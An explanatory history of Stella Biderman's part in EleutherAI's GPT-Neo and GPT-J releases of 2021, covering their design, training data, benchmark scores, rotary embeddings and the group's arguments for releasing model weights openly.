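# Stella Biderman's role in EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J releases of 2021

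## Building, testing and releasing GPT-Neo, July 2020 to March 2021

GPT-Neo and GPT-J are language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write text. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who worked together on Discord, released both in 2021. Both models follow the published design of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020. Stella Biderman, a mathematician who joined EleutherAI in its first summer and later became its executive director, is one of GPT-Neo's five credited authors. That model came out in March 2021. She is not credited on GPT-J, which Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built and EleutherAI released that June.

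A GPT-3-style model is a transformer, a kind of neural network, and generates text from left to right. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-Neo has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

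A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model, and an open release lets anyone download them. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. Approved users could send text to OpenAI's servers and get a continuation back, but OpenAI did not state how large the models behind that service were.

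### EleutherAI's founding and Biderman's arrival

According to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Connor Leahy playfully suggested on a machine-learning Discord server that someone should replicate GPT-3. Another member replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI's retrospective of 7 July 2021, written by Leahy, Biderman, Leo Gao and Eric Hallahan. Leahy, Gao and Sid Black then opened their own server on 7 July 2020. It was first called LibreAI, but the members soon renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek for liberty.

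Biderman was not a founder of EleutherAI. The official history on EleutherAI's website names Leahy, Black and Gao as the founders, and VentureBeat lists the same three. Even a profile of Biderman by her employer, Booz Allen's *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (2023), says the group started with "three people hanging out talking about how cool AI is".

In the 2021 retrospective, which she signed as a mathematician and AI researcher, Biderman writes that a friend introduced her to EleutherAI in the summer of 2020, when she was in low spirits, and that the people there roused her. She had studied mathematics and philosophy and gone to work as a data scientist at Booz Allen, a consulting firm. She told the firm's profile writer that GPT-3 quickly became "a big fascination" of hers. Her background was fairly typical of the group's early members. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues,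 2022), a paper Biderman co-wrote, describes them as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields outside machine learning. According to the paper, the group has no formal membership and people take part if they like, so Biderman joined as a volunteer.

### How the group built GPT-Neo

The developers set out to build a far larger model than those they eventually released. On an early project page, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo*, they gave their primary goal as a GPT-3-sized model, free to the public, with any intermediate models released along the way. Training at that scale takes more computing power than volunteers can normally get. But Leahy still had access to a generous supply of TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks, from an earlier attempt to rebuild GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The TPUs came through the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), a Google programme that lends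 idle TPUs to researchers for free.

In 2020 the group saw no practical way to program TPUs for this job except with TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks. For models too big for a single chip, they also needed Mesh TensorFlow, a more obscure library that runs on top of it. Its user arranges the processors in a grid and assigns each dimension of the computation to a dimension of the grid. The project's final README, the guide that accompanies the code, gives a sample configuration for a model about the size of the smaller release; Ecosyste.ms' *GPT Neo* reproduces it from a copy of the repository. The sample grid is 128 by 2, or 256 processors. Each training step uses 512 texts, so each of the 128 pairs of processors handles four of them (data parallelism). Within a pair, each processor holds half of the 2,048 numbers that represent a token (model parallelism). At 2,048 tokens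 per text and 286,150 steps, the run would cover about 300 billion tokens.

The library was frustrating to use. Black complained in the chat that two functions with nearly the same name did different things, and the retrospective calls TensorFlow's documentation a "kafkaesque nightmare". As a representative example of training, it reproduces a member's outburst about a program that crashed, only in one particular setup, until he moved a single import line to the top of the file. Mesh TensorFlow also limited how large a model the developers could practically train. The code could technically run a training step on a model with more than 200 billion parameters, but so inefficiently that they cited this as one reason for starting again on GPUs, the graphics processors that most other laboratories used.

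GPT-Neo uses local attention in every other layer, according to *GPT-Neo*, a documentation page by Hugging Face, the company that hosts the models for download. This saved computation. In an ordinary, global layer, each token can draw on everything before it, so a text of 2,048 tokens, the longest that GPT-Neo accepts, has about 2.1 million pairs of tokens to compare. In a local layer, each token draws only on a window of 256 tokens, which leaves about 0.49 million pairs, less than a quarter as many. The drawback is that information from further back has to travel through the global layers.

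The group also had to collect its own training text, since OpenAI had neither released GPT-3's data nor described it in detail. It assembled the Pile, 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues explain that they wanted more variety because most large models relied heavily on Common Crawl, a vast scrape of the web that is uneven in quality. Filtered web pages make up 18 per cent of the mix, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14 per cent and a book collection named Books3 12 per cent. The rest includes scientific preprints, program code, court opinions, patents and chat logs. Training software repeats the better sources, so each full pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times. Books3 came from a private file-sharing site, and the paper concedes that the owners of the books had not authorised the site to post them.

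The Pile paper went online on 1 January 2021. The next day Biderman told the whole server that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would supply the GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", try to distil the model into a cheaper one and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. She added that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. The announcement is good evidence that she was by then speaking for the group on its largest plans. It has little bearing on GPT-Neo as released, because the GPUs were for the successor project, GPT-NeoX, and the two GPT-Neo models were trained on Google's TPUs. By 18 January, the project list on EleutherAI's website showed the TPU code as in place and GPU code for models above 200 billion parameters as in development.

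### Months on a hard drive

With the Pile finished and GPT-NeoX still some way off, the group used its TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 2.7 billion. Then, according to the retrospective, "we... promptly forgot about them". The members saw both as proofs of concept on the way to a model a hundred times larger, and they were busier with problems in the code than with publishing the models. The retrospective gives the wait as "several months", which is hard to reconcile with its own order of events, since the release came only eleven weeks after the Pile paper. Either training began before the paper appeared or the wait was shorter than the members remembered.

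Black announced the release on 21 March 2021, writing that the weights had been "sitting around on our hard drives for ages". The archived software record, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo* (2021), has the same date. The weights were free to download under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use, and a notebook let people run the models or train them further on their own data. In the release note on GitHub, EleutherAI also said that it would mostly archive the code and move on to GPT-NeoX.

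Phang and colleagues state that the 2.7-billion-parameter model was then the largest public English model of its kind, with one exception. They discounted an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM because it did worse than much smaller models. The largest model OpenAI had openly released, GPT-2, has 1.5 billion parameters.

### What the tests found

To compare its models with OpenAI's, the group wrote an evaluation harness, open software that runs the same tests in the same way on different language models. This was useful because a score copied from someone else's paper may reflect the test's format as much as the model. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same multiple-choice science questions in two common formats. Mistral-7B, a later open model, scored 50.1 per cent in the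 first format and 72.4 per cent in the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0 per cent in the first and 26.6 per cent in the second.

The main test here is LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage, and the word can be guessed only by following the whole passage. The tests are zero-shot, meaning the model gets no worked examples. The table below shows selected rows from the README's tables. Higher is better for the percentages, and lower is better for the other two columns.

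| Model | Pile, bits per byte | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.7527 | 57.2% | 7.50 | 71.1% | 38.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 1.0468 | 51.2% | 10.63 | 70.8% | 40.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.9631 | 51.6% | 9.95 | 68.9% | 35.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | – | 63.6% | 5.44 | 75.1% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.7165 | 62.2% | 5.63 | 72.1% | 42.7% | 56.5% |
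| GPT-3 2.7B | – | 67.1% | 4.60 | 75.6% | 62.8% | 62.3% |

A model must choose which of two nouns a sentence refers to in Winogrande, which of four endings fits a description in HellaSwag, and which of two methods would work for a physical task in PIQA.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. GPT-Neo 2.7B's perplexity of 5.63 on LAMBADA therefore means an average loss of ln 5.63, or about 1.73 per token. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave the correct token was 1/5.63, or about 18 per cent, roughly equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely words.

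On LAMBADA, GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 62.2 per cent, above the 51.6 of Ada, the smallest model on OpenAI's paid service, but below the 67.1 of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The win over Ada is less impressive than it looks because Ada was probably several times smaller. OpenAI had not disclosed Ada's size, and Gao and colleagues assumed in the Pile paper that it was 2.7 billion parameters. In the README, however, Ada's results on LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA all fall between those of GPT-3 at 125 million and at 350 million parameters. GPT-Neo 2.7B also did worse than GPT-3 1.3B, a model half its size, on all four tests they share, and worse than the older GPT-2 on Winogrande.

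The first column favours GPT-Neo for a different reason. Bits per byte is the loss converted to bits and divided by the number of bytes in the text, so that models which split text into tokens differently can be compared. GPT-Neo scored 0.7165, far better than Ada's 0.9631. But GPT-Neo had been trained on the Pile, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not. The test portion was held out from training but comes from the same 22 sources. An experiment in the Pile paper suggests how much this matters. Gao and colleagues trained identical 1.3-billion-parameter models on 40 GB samples of different collections. The one trained on the Pile scored 0.943 bits per byte on the Pile's test set, and the one trained on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl, scored 1.329. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-Neo and Ada, and it came from the change of training data alone. On LAMBADA the same two models were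 nearly level, at 50.1 and 49.7 per cent. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that some documents may be in both the training and test portions despite their efforts to remove duplicates.

The developers themselves warned that some of their results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were "inconsistent with the values reported in the respective papers". They were looking into the reason and wanted others to test the harness. They also wrote that all the evaluations came from it, which cannot be quite right, because the rows for GPT-3 models of each size match the figures in OpenAI's paper, and OpenAI had not released those models for anyone to test. This mixture of sources may partly explain why GPT-Neo trailed by 20 points on HellaSwag but five on LAMBADA. Testers can score an ending by its total probability or adjust for its length, and the choice can change the result considerably. The ranking on LAMBADA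 seems more reliable than the exact gaps on other tests.

### The evidence for Biderman's part

The software citation for GPT-Neo lists Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Biderman, in that order. Biderman's fifth place is only weak evidence that her share was small, because Hugging Face's Transformers library credits the same five people with her second, and neither list specifies individual contributions.

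The Pile paper lists Biderman second among its twelve authors. Its statement of contributions credits her with coordinating the project and leading the data analysis, the documentation and the analysis of broader impact. She also wrote the parts on authors' consent and copyright law. This is the strongest evidence that her work went into GPT-Neo, and it concerns the data. The same statement credits Black and Leahy with the code for training models.

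Phang and colleagues' citation for the harness lists Biderman third of seventeen authors, after Gao and Jonathan Tow. According to Booz Allen's profile, she "built an evaluation framework for the models" and trained models, but the profile doesn't name GPT-Neo. This doesn't establish that she ran GPT-Neo's tests, and no source identifies who did. The README uses only "we". The closest evidence is the Pile paper, for which Gao performed the evaluations, Black wrote the evaluation code and Jason Phang measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the Pile. Gao is the most likely person to have run GPT-Neo's tests if these roles stayed the same a few months later, but that is a guess.

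Later profiles are less precise. Mozilla's *Stella Biderman* refers to "her work creating models like GPT-Neo", which is accurate, since she is a credited author, but does not specify her tasks.

Biderman's name is most visible on the models' download pages, which she edits as stellaathena, the account that Hugging Face's *Stella Biderman* shows to be hers. That account made 11 of the 13 entries in the edit history of the larger model's page, EleutherAI's *gpt-neo-2.7B* (2021). Another user, LysandreJik, created the page on 30 March 2021, nine days after the weights came out. Biderman made her first two edits the next day and her last in June 2023, which shows that she looked after the page for two years.

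*EleutherAI / gpt-neo-1.3B*, a scan of the smaller model's files by the security company Protect AI, lists 20 changes, 13 of them by Biderman. The dates listed are those of the scans, so they don't show when she made her changes. Her change titled "Adding Evaluation Results" is the newest on the list and came after one that added a file format introduced after 2021. It is therefore not evidence that she tested the model in 2021, and it is unrelated to the scores published with the release.

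## GPT-J: who built it and how well it worked, April to June 2021

By the spring of 2021 the GPT-NeoX code could handle a model as large as the full-size GPT-3, but a worldwide GPU shortage was delaying the hardware. The group still had spare TPUs, and according to EleutherAI's retrospective, members decided to use them for a larger model while they waited. Ben Wang and others were already writing the software for it in JAX, and Black had mentioned their new codebase when he announced GPT-Neo on 21 March.

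JAX is a Google library for numerical computing that compiles Python code for TPUs. In January the group had thought it too immature to rely on. Wang's code, Mesh Transformer JAX, replaced the Mesh TensorFlow layer that had caused so much trouble with GPT-Neo. It uses a JAX operator called xmap, which divides the work along a dimension of the computation that the programmer names. According to the README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Mesh Transformer JAX*, the practical limit on model size was about 40 billion parameters on the TPUs of the time. GPT-J's weights come in eight pieces, which suggests that eight processors shared each copy of the model and that 32 copies ran side by side on the 256 processors.

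Aran Komatsuzaki wrote the release announcement. He reported that the project took far fewer hours of work than other large models, though he didn't say how many, and he took this as evidence that JAX and TPUs were the right tools. According to the retrospective, the usual struggle with the TPUs was indeed much shorter this time.

### Who did what

The announcement's credit list has two names. Wang wrote the code and the demonstration notebook, built part of the web service and ran the experiments. Komatsuzaki proposed the project, drew up the overall plan and the model's settings, advised Wang and wrote the article. Below the list, Komatsuzaki thanks EleutherAI as a whole for "general assistance" and four people for smaller contributions, including Leo Gao, who ran the zero-shot tests on the models GPT-J was compared with.

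Biderman is not on either list, but she is credited with work done after the release. Wang's code produced weights for TPUs, while most people who wanted to try a language model used Hugging Face's Transformers library on GPUs, so somebody had to rewrite the model for that library and convert the weights. Eric Hallahan, who edited the model's download page, *GPT-J 6B*, thanks Biderman and two developers known as Kurumuz and Finetune there for the conversion. The library's own documentation, Hugging Face's *GPT-J*, has only "This model was contributed by Stella Biderman". The download page is more specific, so she probably shared the work and submitted the result. Hugging Face dates the addition to 31 August 2021, almost three months after the release, which would explain why Komatsuzaki did not mention it in June.

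### The design

GPT-J has 6,053,381,344 parameters in 28 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Its builders stayed close to the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They trained it on the Pile for 383,500 steps and 402 billion tokens, according to Hallahan. That is about 1.05 million tokens a step, or 512 texts of 2,048 tokens each.

Most of the changes were meant to speed up training. GPT-Neo had saved computation by using local attention in every other layer. Wang and Komatsuzaki dropped this because it would hardly have helped at GPT-J's size. Wider layers spend a larger share of their time multiplying by the weights, and local attention doesn't reduce that work.

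They also made the attention heads larger. A layer runs several attention computations at once, called heads, each on its own slice of the numbers. GPT-J has 16 heads of 256 numbers each, twice the size of those in the comparable GPT-3 model. Komatsuzaki wrote that this made the model noticeably faster with very little loss of quality.

The third change concerns the order of work inside a layer. In GPT-3, each layer first runs attention and adds the result to its input, then passes the sum through a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. GPT-J gives the same input to both blocks and adds both results at the end:

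- GPT-3: y = x + attention(x), then output = y + feedforward(y)
- GPT-J: output = x + attention(x) + feedforward(x)

When eight processors share a layer, each holds only part of every result, so they have to exchange and add up their parts before the next block can start. The blocks normally run one after the other, which requires two of these exchanges per layer, but running them in parallel requires only one.

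### Rotary embeddings

The remaining change, rotary embeddings, was meant to improve the model's predictions. It is the part of the design with a documented link to Biderman.

In an attention step the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. To set how much an earlier token influences the current one, it takes the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The dot product doesn't depend on how far apart the two tokens are, so the model has to get that information some other way. GPT-3 learns a list of numbers for each position in the text during training and adds it to the token at that position.

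Jianlin Su, who developed rotary embeddings in a series of blog posts in early 2021, rotated the queries and keys instead. In a simple example, two numbers from each list form an arrow on a flat page, and every arrow turns by 30 degrees for each position in the text. A query at position 5 and a key at position 3 might both start as the arrow (1, 0).

1. The query turns by 5 × 30 = 150 degrees and becomes (−0.87, 0.50).
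2. The key turns by 3 × 30 = 90 degrees and becomes (0, 1).
3. Their dot product is (−0.87 × 0) + (0.50 × 1) = 0.50, which is the cosine of the 60 degrees between them.

If both tokens move 100 places further on, the query is at position 105 and ends up at 270 degrees after eight full turns, which gives (0, −1). The key is at position 103 and ends up at 210 degrees, which gives (−0.87, −0.50). The dot product is still 0.50 because the distance between the tokens has not changed.

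If the query starts at an angle φ ahead of the key, and each position turns an arrow by a further θ, the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n is |q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ), where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows. The dot product therefore depends on the positions only through their difference.

The model uses many pairs of numbers that turn at different speeds, because one pair would not be enough to tell distances apart. At 30 degrees a step, the arrow is back where it started after 12 positions, so a token 12 places away would look like one at no distance. GPT-J rotates 64 of the 256 numbers in each head, or 32 pairs, and leaves the other 192 unchanged. By the formula in EleutherAI's published code, the fastest pair turns about 57 degrees per token and the slowest about 16 degrees over a whole text of 2,048 tokens.

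That code is from *Rotary Embeddings: A Relative Revolution*, an article dated 20 April 2021 in EleutherAI's blog feed. Biderman wrote it with Black, Gao, Hallahan, Wang, Charles Foster, Horace He and Phil Wang. The names are listed alphabetically, so her first place doesn't indicate how much she contributed. They credit Su with the method, which was already attracting interest in China, and wanted to bring it to researchers elsewhere. They also tested it against two established methods, GPT-3's learned positions and the relative positions of Google's T5 model. Lower is better in both columns.

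| Position method | Loss, about 125M parameters | Loss, about 1.4B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions (GPT-3) | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| Relative positions (T5) | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

EleutherAI trained the small models on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages, and the larger ones on the Pile. In the larger test, the rotary model converged about 30 per cent faster than the model with learned position embeddings, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than the one with T5's position encoding. EleutherAI found that, with optimised code, rotation slowed training by only 1 to 3 per cent.

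The result was useful for GPT-J because the larger test ran on Wang's code. But that test stopped after about 8 billion tokens, 2 per cent of what GPT-J would be trained on, and a method that learns faster at first may not end up far ahead. Komatsuzaki claimed only "slightly better performance" for the method. The article does not specify who ran which test, so it shows only that Biderman helped explain and promote a method GPT-J used. She was evidently known for promoting it. Phang and colleagues cite a 2021 tweet of hers that begins "Gee Stella, #EleutherAI sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot."

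### Five weeks on borrowed chips

Komatsuzaki reported that the training code processed 151,000 tokens a second on a TPU v3-256, a block of 256 processors. At that speed, 400 billion tokens would take about 31 days, but he gave the actual time as roughly five weeks. The extra four days or so are unsurprising, since the run had to save its progress and TRC, which had lent the TPUs, could take them back at any moment. The README's list of finished tasks includes handling such interruptions.

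He also claimed a gain of about 125 per cent in efficiency over GPT-Neo. This looks odd at first, because GPT-Neo 2.7B ran at 148,000 tokens a second on the same hardware, almost as fast. But the work per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and GPT-J has more than twice as many:

(151,000 × 6.05 billion) ÷ (148,000 × 2.7 billion) ≈ 2.29

So GPT-J's code did about 2.3 times as much work per second, a gain of 129 per cent by this calculation, which is close to Komatsuzaki's rounded figure of 125 per cent. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) repeated the 125 per cent without explaining it. The figure measures speed, not the quality of the model's text. Some of the gain also came from the larger heads and parallel blocks rather than the new software.

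In a 2023 interview for The Changelog's *ANTHOLOGY — Open source AI*, Biderman said "we trained this model in two and a half months", on TPUs that Google was not using at the time. Komatsuzaki's five weeks is the better figure, since he planned the run and wrote about it within weeks. Biderman may have meant the whole project, since 75 days passed between Black's mention of the JAX code on 21 March and the announcement on 4 June, but this is only a guess.

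She also told The Changelog that GPT-J was about four times the size of the largest open model of its type. That is right if she was comparing it with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but EleutherAI had released its own GPT-Neo 2.7B in March, and GPT-J is only 2.2 times as large as that. She mentioned GPT-Neo 2.7B elsewhere in the interview, so perhaps she was comparing EleutherAI's work with what others had released. She was careful in describing who did the work, saying both "we trained that" and "I trained that" of the later GPT-NeoX, but only "we" of GPT-J.

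### How it scored

The figures in the table below come from the zero-shot results on GPT-J's download page, as edited by Hallahan. Curie is one of the models on OpenAI's paid service.

| Model | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5.63 | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-J 6B | 3.99 | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
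| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.00 | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 4.00 | 69.3% | 65.6% | 68.5% | 77.9% |

GPT-J beats GPT-Neo 2.7B on every test, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. It scores slightly higher than GPT-3 6.7B on Winogrande and slightly lower on the other three accuracy tests, but most of the gaps between GPT-J and GPT-3 are too small to mean much. When EleutherAI ran the same tests on GPT-Neo 2.7B, the standard errors were 0.7 points on LAMBADA, 1.4 on Winogrande, 0.5 on HellaSwag and 1.0 on PIQA. If GPT-J's are similar, only its HellaSwag score differs from GPT-3 6.7B's by more than twice the standard error. Komatsuzaki's description of the two models as "roughly on par" seems fair.

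According to the same page, training GPT-J took more computation than training GPT-3 6.7B, 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations against 1.2 × 10²², because GPT-J was trained on more text. The extra computation can't be the whole reason GPT-J came closer to its GPT-3 counterpart than GPT-Neo had. GPT-Neo 2.7B also used more computation than GPT-3 2.7B, 6.8 × 10²¹ operations against 4.8 × 10²¹, and still did worse on every test.

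The GPT-3 6.7B figures are from OpenAI's paper, whereas EleutherAI ran its own evaluation harness on Curie. Curie is therefore the better comparison, if it is similar in size to GPT-J. EleutherAI estimated the sizes of all four models on OpenAI's paid service by testing them and comparing their scores with those in the paper. Curie's scores matched those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and Ada's matched those of the 350-million-parameter model. Ada's match supports the suspicion that it was much smaller than GPT-Neo 2.7B, which had beaten it.

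Hallahan adds that nobody had removed the tests' contents from the Pile, so GPT-J and GPT-Neo may have seen some of the questions, or the passages behind them, in training. OpenAI had the same problem with certain tests for GPT-3. All the scores above may be somewhat too high, and there is no way to tell which model gained most.

#### Why GPT-Neo's HellaSwag score rose by 13 points

The table gives GPT-Neo 2.7B a score of 55.8 per cent on HellaSwag, but the GPT-Neo README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, gives the same model 42.7 per cent. The difference comes from two ways of scoring the same test, and EleutherAI's results for the model list both numbers side by side.

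The harness takes the ending with the best score, out of the four in each HellaSwag question, as the model's answer. The simplest score is the sum of the log probabilities of the ending's tokens. Each additional token makes this sum more negative, so short endings have an advantage. The alternative is to divide the sum by the ending's length in bytes. If one ending has 20 bytes and a sum of −12, and another has 60 bytes and a sum of −18, the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher score per byte (−0.3 against −0.6).

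GPT-Neo's README used the plain total, whereas OpenAI divided by the number of tokens in most of its tests, according to EleutherAI's note on scoring methods. Because the README compared these two kinds of score, GPT-Neo 2.7B seemed to trail GPT-3 2.7B by 20 points on HellaSwag. When both scores account for length, the gap is 7 points, with GPT-Neo 2.7B at 55.8 and GPT-3 2.7B at 62.8. GPT-Neo 2.7B also scores slightly higher than GPT-3 1.3B on this test, which gets 54.7, but lower than that smaller model on the others. A small mismatch remains because GPT-Neo's adjusted scores are divided by bytes rather than tokens. On PIQA, the adjustment only raises GPT-Neo 2.7B's score from 72.1 to 72.9 per cent.

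#### Sample texts

Komatsuzaki also published samples, which give a better feel for the model than the percentages do. Given one multiplication as a prompt, GPT-J answered it and then wrote its own additions and subtractions, all with correct answers. Asked to prove that every cyclic group is abelian (that the order of multiplication makes no difference), it wrote what looked like a proof but assumed that the group was abelian. In a list of facts about geese, it wrote that they are the biggest birds of prey in the world and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour.

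### The release, and the claim to be the largest

Sources differ on the release date. The web address of Komatsuzaki's announcement contains the date 4 June 2021, and Hugging Face gives the same day, but Wikipedia's *GPT-J* gives 9 June. Wang's message to the Discord server begins "Today we are releasing the weights" and links to the announcement, but EleutherAI's retrospective reproduces the message without a date. The model was certainly out by 14 June, when Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021) linked to it. The best-supported date is 4 June, but a blog post's address can keep the date of a draft, and Hugging Face may have copied that date, so the weights could have come out a few days later.

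EleutherAI released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which, like GPT-Neo's licence, allows commercial use. Users could download a 9 GB version for generating text or a 61 GB version for further training. According to InfoQ, Komatsuzaki told one user that any hardware with a little more than 12 GB of memory could in principle run the model. At two bytes each, its 6 billion parameters take up 12 GB.

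In the announcement, Komatsuzaki called GPT-J the best-performing public model of its kind on zero-shot tests. Phang and colleagues, including Biderman, later described it in a paper as the largest public "decoder-only" English model at its release. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-3, only continue a text from left to right. The qualification matters because Google had been releasing large models of a related but different design.

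Even so, the claim depends, as it did for GPT-Neo, on leaving out Megatron-11B, which was already public and has nearly twice as many parameters as GPT-J. The group's reason in 2021 differed slightly from the poor performance that Phang and colleagues cite. Hallahan notes that Megatron-11B's makers had published no comparable scores and that several people who ran the released weights could not reproduce the reported quality, so EleutherAI did not try to test it. The fault may have been in the weights or in the software people used to run them. GPT-J was therefore the largest only among models of its kind that people could get to work as advertised.

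## EleutherAI's reasons for open release, and Biderman's own, 2021 to 2026

In June 2021, the month GPT-J came out, EleutherAI explained its release policy in the blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* The post was about a planned GPT-3-scale model, for which the group still lacked hardware, but most of the reasoning applied equally to the smaller models it had already released.

Connor Leahy probably wrote the post. InfoQ attributed it to him in 2021, and the reference list of *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), by Black, Biderman and colleagues, gives him as its only author. But the post uses "we", mentions Leahy in the third person and ends with a warning that it doesn't cover the beliefs of every member. Nothing suggests that Biderman wrote any of it. She later co-authored a paper, by Phang and colleagues, that cites the post to show how seriously the group considered its releases.

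### Safety research needs the weights

EleutherAI argued that some safety research requires direct access to a large trained model. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out how a model arrives at its output, so they need the numbers inside it, which a paid service that returns only text doesn't provide. Small models are not always a substitute, because some abilities appear only at larger sizes. The group's example was few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt.

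The group thought this research was urgent because the first AI system able to transform society might be little more than a bigger transformer. In that case, researchers could study smaller transformers while those were still harmless. As evidence that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", EleutherAI pointed out that GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. But it said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3 and 165,000 times the size of GPT-J, far larger than anything the volunteers could have built.

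GPT-3's record supports only part of this argument. GPT-3 had been running on OpenAI's servers, where the company chose the users and could cut them off. Its record there is reasonable evidence that a model of that size won't cause a catastrophe of its own accord, wherever it runs. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is no substantial evidence that open release makes a loss of human control more likely, even for far stronger models. But GPT-3's record is much weaker evidence of what people will do with weights of their own. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy, retrain and redistribute the model out of the developer's sight, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, and the developer cannot take it back.

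Size also turned out to be a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model released in August 2025, has fewer parameters than GPT-3, so a limit based on parameters would have missed it. But according to the same source, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model in the company's tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats.

In a 2023 paper, Elizabeth Seger, director of technology policy at the British think tank Demos, examined when opening a model does more harm than good. The interviewer in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* raises the harder question of whether anyone can see that point coming in time. Seger also considered other ways to achieve the aims of open source. For instance, developers could let approved researchers examine the weights under supervision, which would be enough for much interpretability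 work. But EleutherAI wanted to help people without money or a well-known institution behind them, and an approval process would probably turn many of them away.

### The GPT-3 paper had already done the damage

According to the 2021 post, OpenAI did more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 the moment it published the paper. The paper showed that the method was simple, and anyone with enough money could follow it if models kept improving predictably with size. OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best. EleutherAI listed six large models from other organisations, including Megatron-LM, Switch Transformer and Wudao 2.0, and added that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, "just about anyone can".

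This shows that well-funded organisations could get a model like GPT-3, but it does not by itself justify giving one to everybody else. To justify that, EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm. If those few can all build their own models, withholding one from everyone else prevents very little harm. But the most dangerous actors may not be the richest. A government can pay for a model to write its propaganda, whereas a small-time fraudster or a lone attacker may have to wait until somebody releases one for free. EleutherAI gave no source for either 99 per cent figure and did not argue that the most dangerous actors are also the richest.

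The claim that withholding is futile is also hard to reconcile with the case for research access. Open release helps researchers without money because they couldn't otherwise get the model, and it helps attackers without money for the same reason. Biderman told The Changelog in 2023 that thousands of companies and dozens of universities could afford to train a large language model. GPT-NeoX-20B would have cost about $350,000 if the group had paid for its computing. Yet for about two years after GPT-3, she said, almost nobody was training and releasing such models. EleutherAI's releases therefore reached people who would otherwise have had nothing comparable to download, whatever their purpose.

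A related objection is that if every developer measures its model against the last release, risk can rise a little each time without anyone deciding to accept the total. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for releasing gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing open or closed models. They call this standard a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The objection has less force against GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were far smaller than the full-size GPT-3, but the reasoning of 2021 set no limit on release other than the one on size.

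### Withholding models does not protect public debate

Many people feared that language models would fill public discussion with fake text. EleutherAI replied that these models were only the latest tool for manipulating opinion and that society had to fix the underlying weakness. It considered cheap troll farms and the recommendation algorithms of social media far more serious. It also argued that putting a model behind a paid service cost a large company almost nothing and let the company claim it was contributing to safety. The group called language models a "Photoshop for text" and noted that nobody had solved the problem of faked pictures by banning Photoshop.

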